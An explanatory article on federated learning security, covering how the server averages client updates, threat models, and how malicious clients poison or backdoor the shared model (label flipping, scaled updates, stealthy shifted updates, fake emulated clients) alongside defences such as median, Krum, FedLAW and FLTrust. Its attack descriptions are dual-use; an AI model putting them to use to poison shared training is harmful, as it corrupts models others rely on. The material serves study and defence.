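# Malicious clients in federated learning: how a server detects them, expels them and removes their influence

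## How federated learning works and what the server can see

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server keeps the model. The participants, called clients, may be phones, vehicles, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and returns only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server then combines these changes into a new shared version. The term dates from 2016, when McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to collect. Google later used it to predict the next word in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it to recognise the phrase "Hey Siri". Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021),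 in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, also list drug discovery and detecting financial fraud among its uses.

The arrangement protects privacy but makes the system somewhat less secure. Because the server never receives the data, it cannot check directly whether a client trained honestly, and a single dishonest client can corrupt the model that everyone else relies on. The server's operator then has to find that client, shut it out and undo what it did to the model.

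### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server holds the global model $w_t$, a long list of numbers (about 1.66 million for a small image classifier that McMahan and colleagues used). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps. First, the server selects some of the currently eligible clients; a phone may qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients then download $w_t$ and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data, which adjusts its copy of the model in small steps to reduce errors on that data. The server collects the clients' changes to the model, and may drop slow clients once enough others have reported. Finally, it changes the global model by the average of the changes it received.

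Write $S_t$ for the set of clients that take part in round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples on client $k$, and $\Delta_k(t)$ for that client's update, meaning the model it returns minus the model it received. Federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard rule, is then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\,\Delta_k(t), \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}.$$

The weight $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of all the data that the round's participants hold. It has no round index, but its value depends on which other clients are in $S_t$.

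Suppose three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. One parameter of the model is currently 2, and the clients return changes of +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2 for it. The weighted average is 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.14, so the server changes the parameter to 2.14. It does the same for every other parameter. In some papers, the server averages the returned models instead of the updates, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one.

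The server begins every round by sending all participants the same $w_t$, because averaging networks that started from different parameters can produce a worse network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognising networks from different random starting points and averaged their parameters, and the result was worse than either network. When both networks started from the same point, the average did much better than either of them on the full training set.

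Each round only adds something to the model, so a whole training run can take the form of one sum. After $T$ rounds,

$$w_T = w_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\,\sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\,\Delta_k(t).$$

This is the unrolled form of FedAvg, and much of the work on removing malicious clients starts from it. For instance, Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, write the final model as the initial model plus the updates of all rounds. Each client contributes its own terms to this sum, so the obvious idea is to subtract the terms of a client that turns out to be dishonest.

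However, the entries depend on one another. Client 2 computes its update in round 10 by starting from $w_{10}$, which already contains client 1's contributions from rounds 0 to 9. Without client 1, client 2 would have started from a different model and returned a different update. Wu and colleagues also note that any update to the global model affects the updates of all later rounds. The unrolled form is therefore an exact record of the server's additions, but it does not show what the model would have become without one of the clients.

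It also holds only for a server that adds the average update directly to the model. Wang and colleagues describe a more general FedAvg in which the server passes the averaged update to an optimiser. If that optimiser uses momentum, part of one round's update carries over into later steps. With an adaptive optimiser, the server's step is no longer proportional to the updates, so a client's share of the final model is no longer a separate term in a sum.

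### Data that differ from client to client

If all the training examples were shuffled and dealt out to the clients at random, each client would hold a small but representative sample of the whole, and the data would be independent and identically distributed (IID). Real clients seldom have IID data. A phone holds one person's messages and a hospital holds its own patients' scans, so the distribution varies from client to client. McMahan and colleagues define $F_k(w)$ as the average error of model $w$ on client $k$'s data, and $f(w)$ as its average error on all clients' data together. The expected value of $F_k(w)$ equals $f(w)$ if the data are IID, but $F_k$ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$ if they are not. A client that faithfully reduces its own error may then pull the shared model in a direction that helps no other client.

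In the same work, McMahan and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, which they divided among 100 clients with 600 images each. They shuffled the images for the IID version. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit and gave each client two blocks of 300, so most clients had examples of only two digits. Ten clients took part in each round, and each made five passes over its images in batches of ten. The model reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds on the shuffled data and after 229 rounds on the sorted data.

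Training is sometimes faster on non-IID data. In a second experiment, the clients were the speaking roles in Shakespeare's plays, and the model learned to predict the next character of the text. With the same local settings, the model reached its target in 41 rounds when each client kept the lines of its own role, compared with 192 when the lines were spread evenly and at random. McMahan and colleagues suspect that a few roles with many lines made local training especially valuable.

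Non-IID data makes dishonest clients harder to detect because honest clients can look unusual too. A client that has only ones and sevens will return an update quite unlike the others, even if it is honest. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* that defences that search for outliers work well on IID data, but on non-IID data they may reject legitimate updates or accept a carefully disguised malicious one.

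### Phones and institutions

Researchers distinguish two typical settings, "cross-device" learning with phones or sensors and "cross-silo" learning with organisations. Avent and colleagues compare them on many points, of which these matter most for an operator facing a dishonest client:

| | Phones and other devices | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion | Typically 2 to 100 |
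| Availability | A fraction of clients at any one time | Almost all clients, almost always |
| Identity | No client identifiers | Each client has a name or address |
| Participation | Probably once in a training task | Possibly every round |

According to the same survey, a typical training job on phones runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each round uses 50 to 5,000 devices, and 100,000 to 10 million devices in total contribute to the finished model.

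The index $k$ in $\Delta_k(t)$ is assumed to refer to the same client in every round. This assumption holds for a group of twenty hospitals but may not hold for phones. If devices carry no identifiers, the server can number the participants within a round but cannot tell whether number 17 today was number 203 yesterday. It then cannot collect one client's entries from the unrolled sum, and it is hard to bar that client from future rounds. However, a phone that takes part only once has only one entry to remove.

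Other settings fall in between. Wang and colleagues mention networks of road vehicles, which need very reliable connections with little delay. A manufacturer's fleet could well have as many clients as the phone setting and the fixed identities of the institutional one. If so, most methods for tracing and removing a client would at least be applicable.

### What reaches the server

In the plain form of FedAvg the server receives each participant's update and knows which connection it came from. It can keep a list of who took part in which round, compare updates with one another, and test the global model on any data that the operator happens to own. (Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the sum of the updates, takes much of this away.)

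The server does not receive the training data or the labels, and it does not observe the training. In the MNIST experiment above, a client makes five passes over 600 images in batches of ten, which takes 300 small steps. The server receives only the net result and cannot reconstruct the individual steps from it. The server also has to rely on the client for the number of examples $n_k$. In the example with three clients, the client with 100 examples could raise its weight from 0.1 to about 0.53 by reporting 1,000.

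McMahan and colleagues saw no reason for the server to store updates after applying them. They also noted that it does not need to know where an update came from, so clients could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, which takes a similar approach. Each round typically involves a few hundred phones, whose owners stay anonymous. The server adds up their updates in memory and writes nothing to permanent storage until it has combined them all. Bonawitz and colleagues count this as a security benefit, because an intruder in the data centre would find no logs of individual updates to steal.

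Most of the methods for removing a client need those logs. FedEraser, the method of *Federated Unlearning* (2020), gives the server one extra function, which is to retain clients' updates at regular intervals during training. *FAST* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a malicious client's past updates from the finished model, and the survey *Federated Unlearning* (Romandini, Mora and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as keeping the updates of all clients. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) still assumes a server that has stored the global model and the local updates from before the detection, and that can also gather a small clean dataset of its own. An operator who runs the system as its inventors recommended will not have the stored updates these methods need if it finds an attacker late in training.

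Remote attestation lets the server check some of what it cannot see directly. Google's system uses a check built into Android, by which a phone proves that it is a genuine device running the genuine app. Bonawitz and colleagues say that this gives some protection against compromised phones but none against people who use genuine phones to steer the model. Zhang and colleagues' system, Sentinel, attests the training run itself. A recorder in a protected part of the client's processor logs the path the program takes and how it uses key variables such as the weights, the gradients and the loaded dataset. The client signs this log together with a one-time number from the server, so it cannot reuse an old report, and the server accepts the update only if the log matches the expected course of training. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype on Raspberry Pi computers and report low overhead. But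 the scheme requires suitable hardware on every client, and it does not directly defend against someone who tampers with the sensor that supplies the data, so a correct training run on false data would presumably pass.

### Malicious and Byzantine clients

A malicious client here means one that may send any update it likes, alone or in league with others. It may aim to make the model useless or to plant a hidden behaviour in it. Much of the literature calls such a client "Byzantine". The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a paper on computer systems in which faulty components send conflicting information to different parts of the system. The paper compares these components to traitors among a group of generals who must agree on a plan.

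In machine learning, "Byzantine" has come to mean arbitrary behaviour. It no longer implies conflicting messages, since each client reports to just one server. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) includes stalled processes and biased data samples among the causes, so a Byzantine client need not be controlled by an attacker and may just have a broken sensor. Byzantine defences are designed for the worst case, however, and researchers in this field use "Byzantine" and "malicious" largely interchangeably. Guo and colleagues write "terminal" where others write "client", so FAST's "malicious terminals" are malicious clients.

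Blanchard and colleagues also proved that if the server averages the clients' vectors, or combines them with any other fixed non-zero weights, one client that knows what the others will send can make the result equal any vector it chooses. It subtracts the others' weighted contribution from its target and divides by its own weight. In the example above, the client with weight 0.1 might want the parameter to fall by 1 instead of rising by 0.14. The other two contribute +0.09 between them, so it sends (−1 − 0.09) / 0.1 = −10.9, and the parameter drops from 2 to 1. A client with little data has a smaller weight, but it can get the same result by sending a larger number.

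An update of −10.9 is easy to spot next to −0.1 and +0.2, so real attackers have reason to send less conspicuous ones. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could cancel the attack by setting the malicious client's weight to zero, but it would first have to know which client that is.

The operator has four tasks. The first is detection, which means deciding which clients $k$ are malicious from their updates and whatever else reaches the server. Expulsion keeps those clients out of every later $S_t$. Removal means taking out the terms $p_k\,\Delta_k(t)$ that they have already added to the model, along with the effect of those terms on other clients' later updates. Finally, the operator has to check the repaired model against the one that training would have produced without the malicious clients.

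## What malicious clients try to do and what they are assumed to control

A threat model is a statement of what attackers want, what they know and what they can do. An operator needs one before choosing a defence, because a method that stops one careless vandal may fail against a hundred clients that work together. It also helps in reading research, since the same defence can look safe or useless depending on how many clients the experimenters gave the attackers. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, group the choices under objective, knowledge and capability. For an operator who also wants to expel clients, a practical checklist is:

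| Point to settle | Typical answers |
|---|---|
| Goal | General damage; chosen errors; a backdoor |
| Access | The client's training data only; the update itself |
| Knowledge | Own device only; other attackers' updates; honest updates and the server's rule |
| Share of clients | From 0.01% to just under half |
| Collusion | None; a common plan; updates computed together |
| Participation | Random selection; a fixed number of attackers each round; every round |
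| Identity | One lasting identity per client; new identities at will |

In a threat model for a fleet of 10,000 vehicles, the attackers might want to plant a backdoor. They control the updates of at most 1% of the vehicles, and they see the global model and one another's updates but not those of honest vehicles. The server picks 100 vehicles at random for each round, and no vehicle can change its identity.

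How often attackers take part depends on their share of the clients and the server's selection rule. If a share $q$ of a large population is malicious and the server picks $n$ clients, a round contains no attacker with a probability of about $(1-q)^n$. For the fleet this is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, even though the average is one malicious vehicle per round.

Papers differ widely in what they assume attackers know. In *FLAegis* (2025), a paper on a defence, attackers can see each other's updates but not those of honest clients. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), attackers have full knowledge of the system and can cooperate, although the intended clients are hospitals and banks. Assuming strong attackers is useful for testing a defence, because one that withstands them should also withstand weaker attackers, but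 it does not show that an attack is likely.

### Goals and how to measure success

An untargeted attack aims to make the model wrong on as many inputs as possible. Researchers measure it by subtracting the model's accuracy with the attack from its accuracy without it. The loss may be small. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a handwriting model that would normally reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78 to 82% under attack. A provider that has never seen the model trained without the attack may believe that 82% is the best it can get, while a competitor benefits from the difference.

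A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on particular inputs without affecting the rest. A backdoor is a related attack in which the errors appear only when the input has a certain feature. The feature may be artificial, such as a small pattern that the attacker adds to a photo, or natural, such as stripes behind a car. With a natural feature, nobody has to tamper with the input when the model is in use.

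The usual measure for targeted attacks and backdoors is the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{targeted inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer}}{\text{all targeted inputs tested}}.$$

Suppose a trigger is meant to make the model classify any vehicle as a bird. If the model does so for 930 of 1,000 vehicle photos with the trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) is 93%. The test set should not contain real birds, because classifying them correctly would count as a success. A model without a backdoor also mistakes a few vehicles for birds, so its ASR may be slightly above zero. Researchers can calculate the ASR because they planted the trigger, but an operator cannot do so without knowing the trigger.

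Many papers report the attack success rate (ASR) only after the last round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that the ASR can swing widely from round to round. They average it over the last 10% of rounds, and also report its variation and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In one of their tests, a backdoor reached a high ASR but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed, which an operator would probably notice.

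### False labels, backdoors and scaled updates

Label flipping requires access only to a client's data. The attacker replaces correct labels with wrong ones, and the client then trains as usual. In one common scheme for ten digits, label $y$ becomes $9-y$, so zeros are labelled as nines. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that more flipped data makes the update larger and more harmful, but also easier for some defences to filter out.

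The attacker plants a backdoor through the data by adding examples that contain the trigger and carry the chosen label. *FedGuard* (2025), another paper on a defence, gives the example of a trigger made by setting certain pixels of an image to fixed values. If the client also keeps its ordinary examples, its model learns both the real task and the backdoor, and the same update contains both.

An attacker who controls the update itself can do more. The simplest method is to multiply the update by a large number. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted clients return +0.2 for some parameter and the attacker returns −0.3. The average is +0.15, but it falls to −0.12 if the attacker multiplies its update by ten and sends −3. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest a factor as large as $10^{20}$ against plain averaging.

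Simple defences stop this. If the server takes the median instead of the average, the result stays at +0.2. If it limits every value to between -0.5 and +0.5 before averaging, the result is +0.13. Norm bounding works like this second defence, but limits the length of the whole update instead of a single value. Chen and colleagues also found that scaling can noticeably harm the model's ordinary accuracy, and they advise against it for attackers who want to stay hidden.

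### Updates that stay close to the honest ones

Honest updates differ from one another, and attackers can hide within that spread. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg described such an attack in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). As Shejwalkar and colleagues summarise it, the attackers calculate the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates available to them, separately for each parameter. They then all send

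$$\mu + z\sigma,$$

where $z$ is a modest number that depends on how many clients are honest and how many are malicious.

Suppose seven honest clients return 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The mean and the median are both 0.20, and the standard deviation is 0.10. Three attackers take $z=-1$ and each send 0.10, one standard deviation below the mean and the same value as one honest client. The average of all ten values falls to 0.17. The median, though a good defence against one huge value, falls further, to 0.125. Small shifts like these can add up to serious damage over many parameters and rounds.

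*Fall of Empires* (Cong Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes an attack in which malicious clients estimate the average honest update and send a small negative multiple of it. Many robust aggregation rules guarantee only that their result is close to the honest average, which late in training may be tiny compared with the differences between clients. If the honest values for a parameter range from −0.3 to +0.3 and average +0.02, a result of −0.02 is very close to the average but still moves the parameter the wrong way.

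Small shifts can also cancel out if their direction keeps changing. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how often two earlier attacks reversed the sign of a parameter's change from one round to the next. One reversed more than 35% of the signs in every round, and the other reversed more than 40% during roughly the last 1,500 rounds. Their attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction for each parameter at the start and keeps it. The attackers compare the global models they receive to see whether the attack is working, and they send smaller updates if the server seems to be filtering them out.

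All these attacks involve some coordination, but *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) showed that attackers can do without it. Each malicious client calculates its honest update and then shifts it in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the shift on how much the global model has changed between past rounds, which is a rough guide to how much honest clients differ. It doesn't need messages from other attackers or knowledge of which defence the server uses. An operator therefore cannot rely on catching attackers by their communication.

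### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that most research on untargeted attacks assumes far too many malicious clients. The papers they reviewed typically assumed that 20 to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a large network of hijacked devices or compromise a popular app. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. People with that much access could make money more directly, for instance through bank fraud or ransomware.

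They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can change only the data and 0.01% for those who can change updates. For Gboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones.

To test these shares, they trained a handwriting model with 34,000 clients over 500 rounds, and the server picked 50 clients for each round. When 0.01% of clients are malicious, one takes part in about one round in 200, or two or three times in the whole run. With plain averaging, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points from 82.3%, according to the paper's detailed results. Its introduction gives a much larger drop for the same attack, from 83.4% to 73.4%. With norm bounding or another robust rule, the loss was at most about 1 point. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that phone systems in production are highly robust and that defences that need little computation are enough.

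The result for plain averaging is weaker than it looks, because they recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. They say one scaled update is enough to ruin the model completely, but if that happens in round 300, the best accuracy from the first 299 rounds still counts. An operator who saves old models and has good test data could return to the best one, but simply releasing the final model could mean releasing a ruined one.

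Cao and Gong (2022) similarly objected in *MPAF* that security is about the worst case and that a malicious client may be selected just before training ends. In the handwriting experiment, the chance of at least one attacker in the last ten rounds is about 5%. Larger rounds raise the risk. With 5,000 phones per round, the upper end of the typical range in the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, about 39% of rounds would include an attacker even if only 0.01% of phones were malicious.

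Their main reply was that attackers do not need to hijack real phones, because they can run many fake ones on a single computer with free Android emulators. Fake clients have no real data, but they receive the global model. In MPAF, each fake client sends an update that points from the current global model towards a useless, randomly initialised one, multiplied by a large factor. With 10% fake clients, this cut accuracy on a shopping dataset by 32%, even though the server used a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter, and had been given the number of fake clients.

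Shejwalkar and colleagues had explicitly excluded this case, assuming that production systems keep out fake accounts. They said a provider that lets in millions of them should fix that before using federated learning. The dispute is therefore largely about how well a system checks identities. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, accept that Gboard and Siri are well protected but think applications built on third-party software may not be.

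Mozaffari and colleagues also tested a mixture. The attacker hijacks a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to many fake clients, which can then produce much more convincing updates. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with 1,000 clients and non-IID data. The server picked 25 clients per round for 2,000 rounds and combined their updates by the median. Costs assume that a hijacked device sells for $1 and that one in a hundred has the right application. With attackers making up 20% of all clients, the results were:

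| Attackers | Best accuracy reached | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | 32.78% | $251 |
| 1 hijacked, 249 fake | 13.29% | $250 |
| 3 hijacked, 247 fake | 11.71% | $300 |
| 5 hijacked, 244 fake | 11.49% | $500 |
| 200 hijacked | 10.61% | $20,000 |

Random guessing would give 10%. With one real client's data, the fake clients did almost as much harm as 200 hijacked ones, at about an eightieth of the cost. The prices are rough assumptions, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if they were considerably wrong.

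Mouri and colleagues revived the argument that malicious clients could be hijacked devices. They suggest that malware could spread through an infected app or software update and then attack from each device separately, without a central server controlling it. In their main tests, 20% of clients were malicious. On handwritten digits, the loss of accuracy over the last tenth of training ranged from about 7 to 81 percentage points, depending on the server's rule for combining updates. The most effective rule was FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small trusted dataset of its own and compares the clients' updates with the result. The PoisonedFL attack did poorly against several defences in these tests, although Xie and colleagues had reported that it broke eight.

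XFED removes the need to coordinate infected devices, but an attacker still has to infect them. In a test with 50,000 clients, controlling 20% means infecting 10,000 devices. The experiments show what happens once an attacker has that many, but Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument that getting them would be too expensive remains largely unanswered.

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks under moderate assumptions. Between 1% and 10% of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round and used plain FedAvg. The clients had non-IID data and unreliable connections, and the attackers did not scale their updates. Several of the attacks had succeeded almost everywhere under idealised conditions, but under these realistic ones the results depended heavily on the dataset. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, three attacks did poorly at every share of malicious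 clients, while one that targets unusual inputs stayed effective. Several attacks still worked well on photos and text. Increasing the share of malicious clients did not always strengthen the backdoor.

Random selection makes backdoors less reliable but does not rule them out. However, even 1% is a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attackers who change updates. The published results also do not cover untargeted attacks. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning and found that only three had a built-in robust rule. Simple defences may be enough for many phone systems, but an operator cannot assume that the software includes one.

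When the clients are institutions, there are too few of them for the malicious share to be tiny. One dishonest hospital in a group of twenty is 5% of the clients, and it may take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in this setting because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems. Even if they are right, these safeguards do not limit the damage if an attack happens.

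### An honest server, a minority of attackers and fixed identities

Most work on detection and removal assumes that the server is honest. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025), for example, assumes that the server follows the procedure correctly and that attackers cannot influence how it combines updates. Attackers may still try to abuse the removal procedure by triggering it repeatedly. Assuming an honest server is natural for an operator defending its own system, but the assumption can fail. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an insider at the app's developer could reach a large share of clients and could probably control the server as well.

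Researchers also usually assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, give a formal version. At most $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious; they may cooperate perfectly and read every message. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average honest update and $V$ the average squared distance of the honest updates from it. A robust rule with result $F$ then guarantees

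$$\lVert F-\bar{x}\rVert^2 \le \kappa V.$$

A smaller $\kappa$ means better protection. For good rules, $\kappa$ grows roughly in proportion to $f/(n-2f)$. With ten clients, this fraction is 0.125 for one attacker, 0.75 for three and 2 for four. With five attackers, the denominator is zero and the guarantee disappears, because if half of the clients send one kind of update and half send another, the server cannot tell from the updates alone which half is honest. It needs other evidence, such as trusted data of its own.

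The limit applies to each round, so malicious clients can exceed it in a small round even when their share of all clients is within it. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, at least five of the ten will be malicious in about 15% of rounds.

Gupta and colleagues also assume that the malicious clients are the same ones throughout, although the server does not know which they are. Fake identities, which security researchers call Sybils, undermine both this assumption and the limit of one half. In a system with 1,000 honest clients, 112 fake ones make up 10% of the total and 251 make up 20%. An attacker would need 1,001 for a majority, which would cost about $1,000 at a dollar each. The attackers' share of the clients therefore depends much more on how many identities they can register than on how many people are behind the attack.

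Fake identities also make expulsion much less useful, since an expelled attacker can come back under a new name. If the attacker uses a new identity every round, the server has no history by which to judge it and cannot find all its contributions to remove them. The server has the same problem with phones that carry no identifiers.

A contract between hospitals largely solves this problem. For phones, the Android check that Bonawitz and colleagues describe can block emulators, but not attackers with real phones. At $25 each, 251 phones would cost about $6,300, far more than emulating that many but still affordable for a determined attacker.

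## Detecting malicious clients and deciding whom to expel

A server can protect the model without knowing who is attacking it by using robust aggregation, which replaces the average of the updates with a rule that limits how far a few extreme updates can pull the result. Detection tries to identify the malicious clients so that the operator can expel them. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), robust rules alone cannot fully undo an attack, because the malicious clients remain in the system. However, detection often flags honest clients.

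### Limiting the damage without naming anyone

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter of the model separately. Let $v_{(1)} \le v_{(2)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$ be the values that $n$ clients return for one parameter, in ascending order. The median is the middle value, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even. The trimmed mean drops the $b$ lowest and the $b$ highest values and averages the rest:

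$$\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} v_{(i)}.$$

The server should set $b$ to at least the number of malicious clients, which works only if they are fewer than half.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and picks one of them. The server assumes that at most $f$ clients are malicious and gives each client $k$ the score

$$s_k = \sum_{j \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_j - \Delta_k \rVert^2,$$

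where $N_k$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_k$. The update with the lowest score becomes the result of the round, and the server ignores all the others.

Suppose four honest clients return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a model with a single parameter, and an attacker returns 10. The mean is 2.84, while the median and the trimmed mean with $b=1$ are both 1.1. Krum with $f=1$ scores each client by the sum of squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The honest clients score 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05, and the attacker scores 156.65, so Krum picks 1.0 or 1.1. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum don't use the weights $p_k$, so a client gains nothing by overstating how much data it has.

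Whatever the attacker sends in this example, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1, close to the honest clients' average of 1.05. It stays this close only because the honest clients nearly agree, which is less likely when their data is non-IID. If they returned 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, their average would still be 1.05, but the attacker could move the median anywhere between 0.1 and 2.

Differences between clients' data also make robust rules discard useful information. Suppose only two of ten clients have pictures of sevens, and some parameter matters only for recognising sevens. Those two clients return 1 for it and the other eight return 0. The mean is 0.2, so the model learns something about sevens, but the median is 0, which discards what the two clients contributed. Krum discards even more because it uses only one client's update in each round.

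Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, with 100 clients and non-IID data. Without any attack, the error rate was 16% with plain averaging, 24% with the trimmed mean, 25% with the median and 54% with Krum. When they made 20% of the clients malicious and used attacks designed against each rule, the error rate rose to 72% for the trimmed mean, 75% for the median and 90% for Krum, which is no better than guessing. This happened even though the server was given the exact number of malicious clients wherever a rule needed it.

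Parsa and colleagues published a broader comparison in 2025. They divided the MNIST digits among 200 clients in ten groups, one for each digit. With moderate skew, 60% of a digit's images went to its group, and with strong skew 90% did. They concentrated the malicious clients, which flipped their labels, in a few groups. With strong skew and 40% malicious clients, these clients held about 93% of the images of four digits. The table shows the accuracy in per cent; the last row is the team's own method, FedLAW.

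| Rule | Moderate skew, 10% malicious | Moderate skew, 40% malicious | Strong skew, 10% malicious | Strong skew, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 92.7 | 77.7 | 88.1 | 56.1 |
| Median | 92.1 | 90.3 | 88.1 | 72.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 92.2 | 90.1 | 88.5 | 71.2 |
| Krum | 86.1 | 86.4 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| FedLAW | 92.6 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 87.5 |

With 10% malicious clients, the median and the trimmed mean gain almost nothing over plain averaging. At 40% they add 12 to 17 percentage points, but with strong skew they still reach only just above 70%. Krum's accuracy barely changes with the number of attackers, and it even beats the median in the last column. But on the harder images of CIFAR-10, with strong skew and 40% malicious clients, Krum reached 16%, compared with 41% for plain averaging.

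A robust rule can also give lower accuracy than plain averaging. Parsa and colleagues tested the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, in which the malicious updates stay within the spread of the honest ones. With strong skew and 40% malicious clients, accuracy on the digits was 84% with plain averaging, 70% with FedLAW, 57% with the trimmed mean, 56% with the median and 12% with Krum. However, plain averaging offers no protection against a single huge update.

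### Learning how much weight each client deserves

FedLAW learns the clients' weights during training. Each client first sends its gradient, the direction in which it would change the model, and the server combines the gradients using the current weights to make a provisional model. The server sends this model back, and each client returns a new gradient and its loss, a measure of the model's error on that client's data. A client gains weight if its original gradient agrees with the overall direction of the group's new gradients, and loses weight if it reports a high loss. The server then keeps a fixed number of the largest weights, sets the others to zero and caps each remaining weight so that no client can dominate.

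The weights can also be used for detection, since a client with a weight of almost zero is a suspect. However, Parsa and colleagues used the true share of attackers to set the number of clients to keep. An operator would have to estimate that share or, as they suggest, start by keeping every client and gradually reduce the number.

The server also relies on losses that the clients report themselves. In one test, 40% of clients reversed their updates, added a little noise and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. Their weights still fell to nearly zero, but this took until about round 28 instead of round 22.

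To reduce communication, Parsa and colleagues update the weights only during the first 20 rounds, because they assume that attacks start early. A client that behaves well for 20 rounds and attacks in the 21st would keep its weight. The server can keep updating the weights after that, but each round with an update needs a second exchange with every client.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

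FLTrust gives the server a reference of its own. The operator collects a small clean dataset, about 100 examples in most of the experiments, and the server trains on it in every round just as a client would. Let $\Delta_0$ be the resulting server update. The server gives each client the trust score

$$TS_k = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle \Delta_k, \Delta_0\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right).$$

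The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions, in which case the score becomes zero. The server then rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes the average weighted by trust:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_k TS_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k.$$

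For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). One honest client sends (0.8, 0.6), which scores 0.8 and already has length 1. Another sends (1.2, −1.6), which scores 0.6 and is scaled down to (0.6, −0.8). An attacker sends (−30, 40), whose cosine with the server's update is −0.6, so its score is 0. The average weighted by these scores is about (0.71, 0). A plain average of the three original updates would have been about (−9.3, 13).

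Both the zero floor and the rescaling are necessary. When Cao and colleagues removed the floor, every attack on the digits raised the error rate to at least 90%. When they removed the rescaling, scaled backdoor updates raised the error rate to 94%. The server's update must also serve only as a reference and stay out of the average. When they included it with a trust score of 1, an attack designed against FLTrust caused an error rate of 94%, compared with 6% for the standard version.

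With 20% malicious clients, FLTrust's error rate under untargeted attacks was at most 4 percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without an attack, across six datasets. The backdoor success rate was at most 3%. FLTrust still relied heavily on the clients' updates. On non-IID digits, its error rate was 5%, compared with 21% for a model trained only on the server's 100 examples.

Collecting 100 examples is often affordable. Cao and colleagues mention that Google created such a dataset by asking employees to type with Gboard, and that a company could pay people to label some digits. Making the dataset representative is harder. They report that FLTrust works if the server's data do not differ too much from the clients' data overall. Even then, a hospital that treats a rare disease missing from the server's examples might send an update at right angles to the server's and receive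 a score of zero, although its data are the most valuable to the model.

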